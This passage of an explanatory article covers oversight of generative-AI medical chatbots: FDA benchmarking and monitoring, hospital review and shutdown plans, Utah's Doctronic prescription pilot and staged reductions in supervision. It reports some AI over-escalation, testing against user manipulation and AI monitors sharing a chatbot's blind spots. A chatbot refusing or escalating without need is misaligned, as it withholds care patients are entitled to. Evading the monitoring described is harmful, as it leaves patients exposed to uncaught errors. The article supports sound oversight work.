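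A therapy chatbot can also move along the scale during a single conversation. It might start by explaining why people sleep badly and, twenty messages later, advise a woman to confront her husband. The FDA therefore wants to assess realistic long conversations as well as single replies.

### Exams before release, checks afterwards

Companies usually test medical software on a representative sample of what users might enter. The FDA doubts that this is practical for generative AI because the range of possible inputs and outputs is too large, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Medical schools cannot test students on every patient they might meet either, so the FDA is considering something like medical training, with exams followed by supervised practice.

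The exam, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would run prepared cases through the finished product, including its instructions and safety checks, not just the language model inside it. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would use the ones that fit its device. For a therapy chatbot, the most important is probably recognising danger. Testers would measure how long the chatbot takes to escalate as a conversation gets worse, and would mark it down for escalating unnecessarily as well as for missing an emergency. Other elements cover whether it stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, whether it expresses false confidence, and whether it gives the same advice when a patient rephrases a question.

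The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five ways to do this, in increasing order of rigor:

1. Run the chatbot on information from real patients.
2. Run it alongside ordinary care, with its answers hidden from the people giving that care.
3. Have trained actors talk to it.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

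Many clinical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a chatbot with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician in practice. A chatbot could outperform the median clinician and still fall short of the panel. The median clinician seems the fairer standard for a patient who would otherwise see an ordinary doctor, though a patient with no access to a doctor might benefit from a chatbot that meets neither standard.

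After release, the company might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. Repeating the benchmarks is the best way to check an update, provided there are enough test cases. Suppose an update cuts the share of simulated crises that a chatbot recognises from 90% to 85%. The standard error of the new result would be about five percentage points with 50 cases, which is as large as the drop, but only about one point with 1,000 cases, which would make the drop clear.

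A fixed set of cases can't show that real patients have started asking about something else, so people also need to read real conversations. Drift monitoring uses statistics that a computer can collect every day, such as patients' ages and how often the chatbot escalates. If crisis alerts fall by half in the week after an update, somebody should find out whether fewer patients are in danger or the detector has got worse.

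The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. They could read every conversation, and few services can afford to pay clinicians to do that. However, an AI monitor built on the same language model as the chatbot may make the same mistakes.

### Trading evidence before release for monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a chatbot's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies get through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a pre-release study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

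Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical that it will happen. The FDA has already said in guidance that later data may sometimes fill gaps in the evidence for a device, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

The trade makes sense for errors that are fairly common and show up quickly. A wrong insulin dose affects the next morning's glucose reading, so a company could detect a fault within days. It makes much less sense for suicide, which is so rare that a company might need years of data to notice an increase. Monitoring is also a poor way to find out whether a chatbot works. People on the waiting list improved in the Therabot trial, so a company that monitored its users without a comparison group could easily credit its chatbot with improvement that would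 have happened anyway.

### What the comments disputed

The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is about who should be responsible for a device's safety and performance. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. A similar disagreement arose in 2025, when the FDA asked about monitoring AI devices. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring, and device companies asked the agency to use its existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive.

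The medical groups have a good case on benchmarks and updates, because developers control both. But a developer won't know that a patient went to hospital two days after a conversation unless someone tells it. Hospitals and clinics will have to do some of the monitoring even if developers carry most of the responsibility.

Business groups were more concerned about the risk scales. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating both independence and consequences, but says the line between informing and directing is unclear. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, because two companies could otherwise rate similar products differently. It also worries that if boundaries are sharp, a small change in wording could lead to much heavier requirements, and companies could design around the boundary instead of reducing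 the risk.

The Chamber objects to testing "competency" in general and prefers to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since most of the FDA's ten elements are already close to specific tasks.

The FDA and the Chamber disagree more sharply about tools that patients use directly. The FDA may rate a function as riskier when the user is a patient, because patients often can't tell whether an answer is wrong. The Chamber replies that a tool that gives a patient something to discuss at a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That is true if the discussion happens, but some clinicians in the Boston study of AMIE had no chance to read the transcript beforehand. A company that cites a later human check as a reason for a lower risk rating should have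 to show how often that check happens.

### What a hospital needs to put in place

Hospitals can't leave all this to the FDA. Its former commissioner Robert Califf has said the agency can't oversee AI alone after release, according to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025). At an FDA meeting in 2024, Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, said local governance was probably more important than national, RAPS reported.

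Health systems don't seem to have published detailed arrangements for monitoring supervised chatbots. The closest public examples, such as Alan's 0.5% random sample and Included Health's daily reading during its pilot, come from companies. But most hospitals already monitor drugs and equipment and could adapt those methods.

Suppose a hospital offers a therapy chatbot to 500 patients. The hospital should first put one person in charge of it, probably a clinician with paid hours for the job and a deputy to cover holidays. A committee can advise this person, but one that meets monthly can't respond quickly when several patients get bad advice.

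The owner needs a log of every error, near miss, false alarm and complaint. Each entry should include the patient's words, the chatbot's reply, what happened next, and which version of the software was running. Without the version number, she might see six similar errors in March and not realise they all followed an update. The developer should combine reports from all its customers, because a fault that appears once in each of 20 hospitals will look minor to each one.

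The sampling plan should include some random conversations, some that the software has flagged, and extra ones after an update. By the rule of three, reading 300 random conversations gives about a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs in 1% of them. If reviewers recognise only one error in three, they need to read about 900 for the same chance of finding it. At three minutes each, that takes 45 hours, which the hospital could manage after a major update but probably not every week. When reviewers find a serious fault, they should search all the stored conversations for similar ones, since software can do most of the search in minutes.

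Version control means knowing which version is running and deciding when it changes. The hospital's contract should require notice of updates and a way to return to the previous version. Once a new version passes the hospital's own tests, it could go to 5% of patients first. Innolitics has suggested repeating a test every night, in case the supplier changes the language model without notice. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which suppliers could describe their models and commit to announcing updates. Hospital staff still have to read update notices even when the FDA has agreed to certain changes in advance, as it did for UpDoc.

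Finally, someone must be able to switch the chatbot off at any hour. Any clinician on duty should be able to do this, but only the owner should be able to restart it. The hospital could decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown, such as one serious injury that the chatbot probably caused, or two missed crisis messages in a week. A shutdown also has risks, because a patient who writes to the chatbot every night may find it gone when he feels worst. The hospital therefore needs a current list of patients, a message that tells them where to get help, and staff to phone those at higher risk. A yearly practice run would show whether the phone numbers are right.

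### When a good record justifies less supervision

A service that has supervised thousands of conversations without serious harm will want to supervise fewer. The argument for this is that clinicians have found few serious errors in many cases, future cases will be similar, and the clinicians' time would now do more good elsewhere. Similar reasoning already allows trainee surgeons to operate alone after enough supervised operations. Reviewing a chatbot forever would also be wasteful if its errors were rarer than the reviewers' own.

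A chatbot's good record may be too short to reveal rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of 250 patients has a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The record also counts only the errors that reviewers noticed, and they may have missed many.

A developer can replace a chatbot's language model overnight. The new version is likely to be better, but nobody has supervised it yet, whereas a surgeon who has finished training is still the same person a year later.

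The mix of patients also changes as a service expands. Early patients have often passed strict eligibility checks, as in the AMIE and Mo studies. If a service relaxes supervision and widens its eligibility rules at the same time, its staff won't be able to tell which change caused any increase in harm.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in supervision with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. After patients confirm that they are in the state, the system checks their prescription history and asks clinical questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system can renew 191 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that it can't start a new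 treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

In the first phase, a physician reviews each prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, according to Healthesystems. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. Both describe a later phase with less checking, which Fierce Healthcare says will rely on random samples.

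Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives a different threshold, the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. If 250 patients each renewed one drug, spread evenly over 191 drugs, there would be only one or two cases per drug. With 250 prescriptions in each class, the state would have far better evidence about every kind of drug before the checks ended.

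Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026.

| What the AI did | Share of cases | What the physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72% | The first reviewer agreed with 91% of these |
| Escalated to a physician | 28% | Appropriate in 69% of these, too cautious in 31% |

When the first physician wanted more information about a recommended renewal, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This is a lenient standard, because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one physician objected. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

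A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention new kidney trouble and the AI doesn't ask, the AI and the physician may both approve a drug that is no longer safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to the patient's existing health record as a condition of the pilot. Reviewers should compare the AI's information with that record for at least a random sample of renewals. Otherwise the state will learn much less about the information the AI misses than about how well it reasons.

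Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can respond to the cautious escalations by tuning the system to approve more renewals. These escalations made up about 9% of all cases, so tuning could save physicians a lot of work. But at a looser setting, the system would probably also approve some renewals that physicians would have wanted to see. The company would need to have physicians check the new setting before release, because the first five months of results came from the stricter one.

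In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and said it had learned of the pilot only after it began. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and later set up a working group with the board. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

Prescription renewals are a sensible place to try reducing supervision, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and patients can come to harm if they run out while waiting for a doctor. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that patients must be told they are dealing with AI. None of this shows that Doctronic's AI could safely choose a new drug, and success with stable patients wouldn't justify letting a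 therapy chatbot run without review.

### The FDA's pilot before authorisation

Utah is gradually removing the physician's check. The FDA's TEMPO pilot, which includes Limbic's Unpacked, keeps a clinician in charge but lets some devices reach patients before the agency authorises them. The FDA began taking applications in January 2026 and expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas. One area covers depression and anxiety, another chronic musculoskeletal pain, and two cover heart, kidney and metabolic conditions at different stages.

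Applicants may need to show that their device is adequately safe and explain why they expect it to help. The FDA also suggests that they submit a plan for monitoring patients, performance goals, a statistical plan, and a date for seeking authorisation. They might report every six months on adverse events, new risks and progress. Outside the Medicare programme, a company still needs authorisation before it can offer the device for the same treatment.

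The pilot's legal basis is uncertain. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questions whether the law lets the FDA exempt chosen companies while requiring others with similar devices to get authorisation first.

TEMPO is a promising way to gather evidence because companies plan their data collection before they enrol patients. But a performance goal does not replace a comparison group. Six months is also too long to wait to learn about a bad update, so clinics that use these devices should keep their own logs.

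### Reducing supervision in steps

A service can test a reduction in supervision much as it would test a treatment. Suppose clinicians read every conversation the next day and the service wants to move to weekly review. It could randomly assign half of its lower-risk patients to each schedule for six months and keep the same crisis alerts for everyone. Independent clinicians would later read a sample of conversations from both groups, without knowing which group each came from, and count the problems that supervisors had missed or caught too late. The service would also compare emergency visits, dropouts and symptom scores.

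Serious harms would probably be too rare to compare directly, but late corrections would be common enough to count. The service should decide in advance how many extra late corrections it would accept, or it will be tempted to accept whatever number it finds.

A service should reduce supervision for one kind of advice at a time. For example, clinicians could stop reading conversations about sleep diaries long before they stop reading those about medication. If the language model changes, they should return to daily review until the new version has passed the same tests as the old one. Clinicians should always keep reading a small random sample of conversations, because otherwise they may not find out if they have reduced supervision too far.
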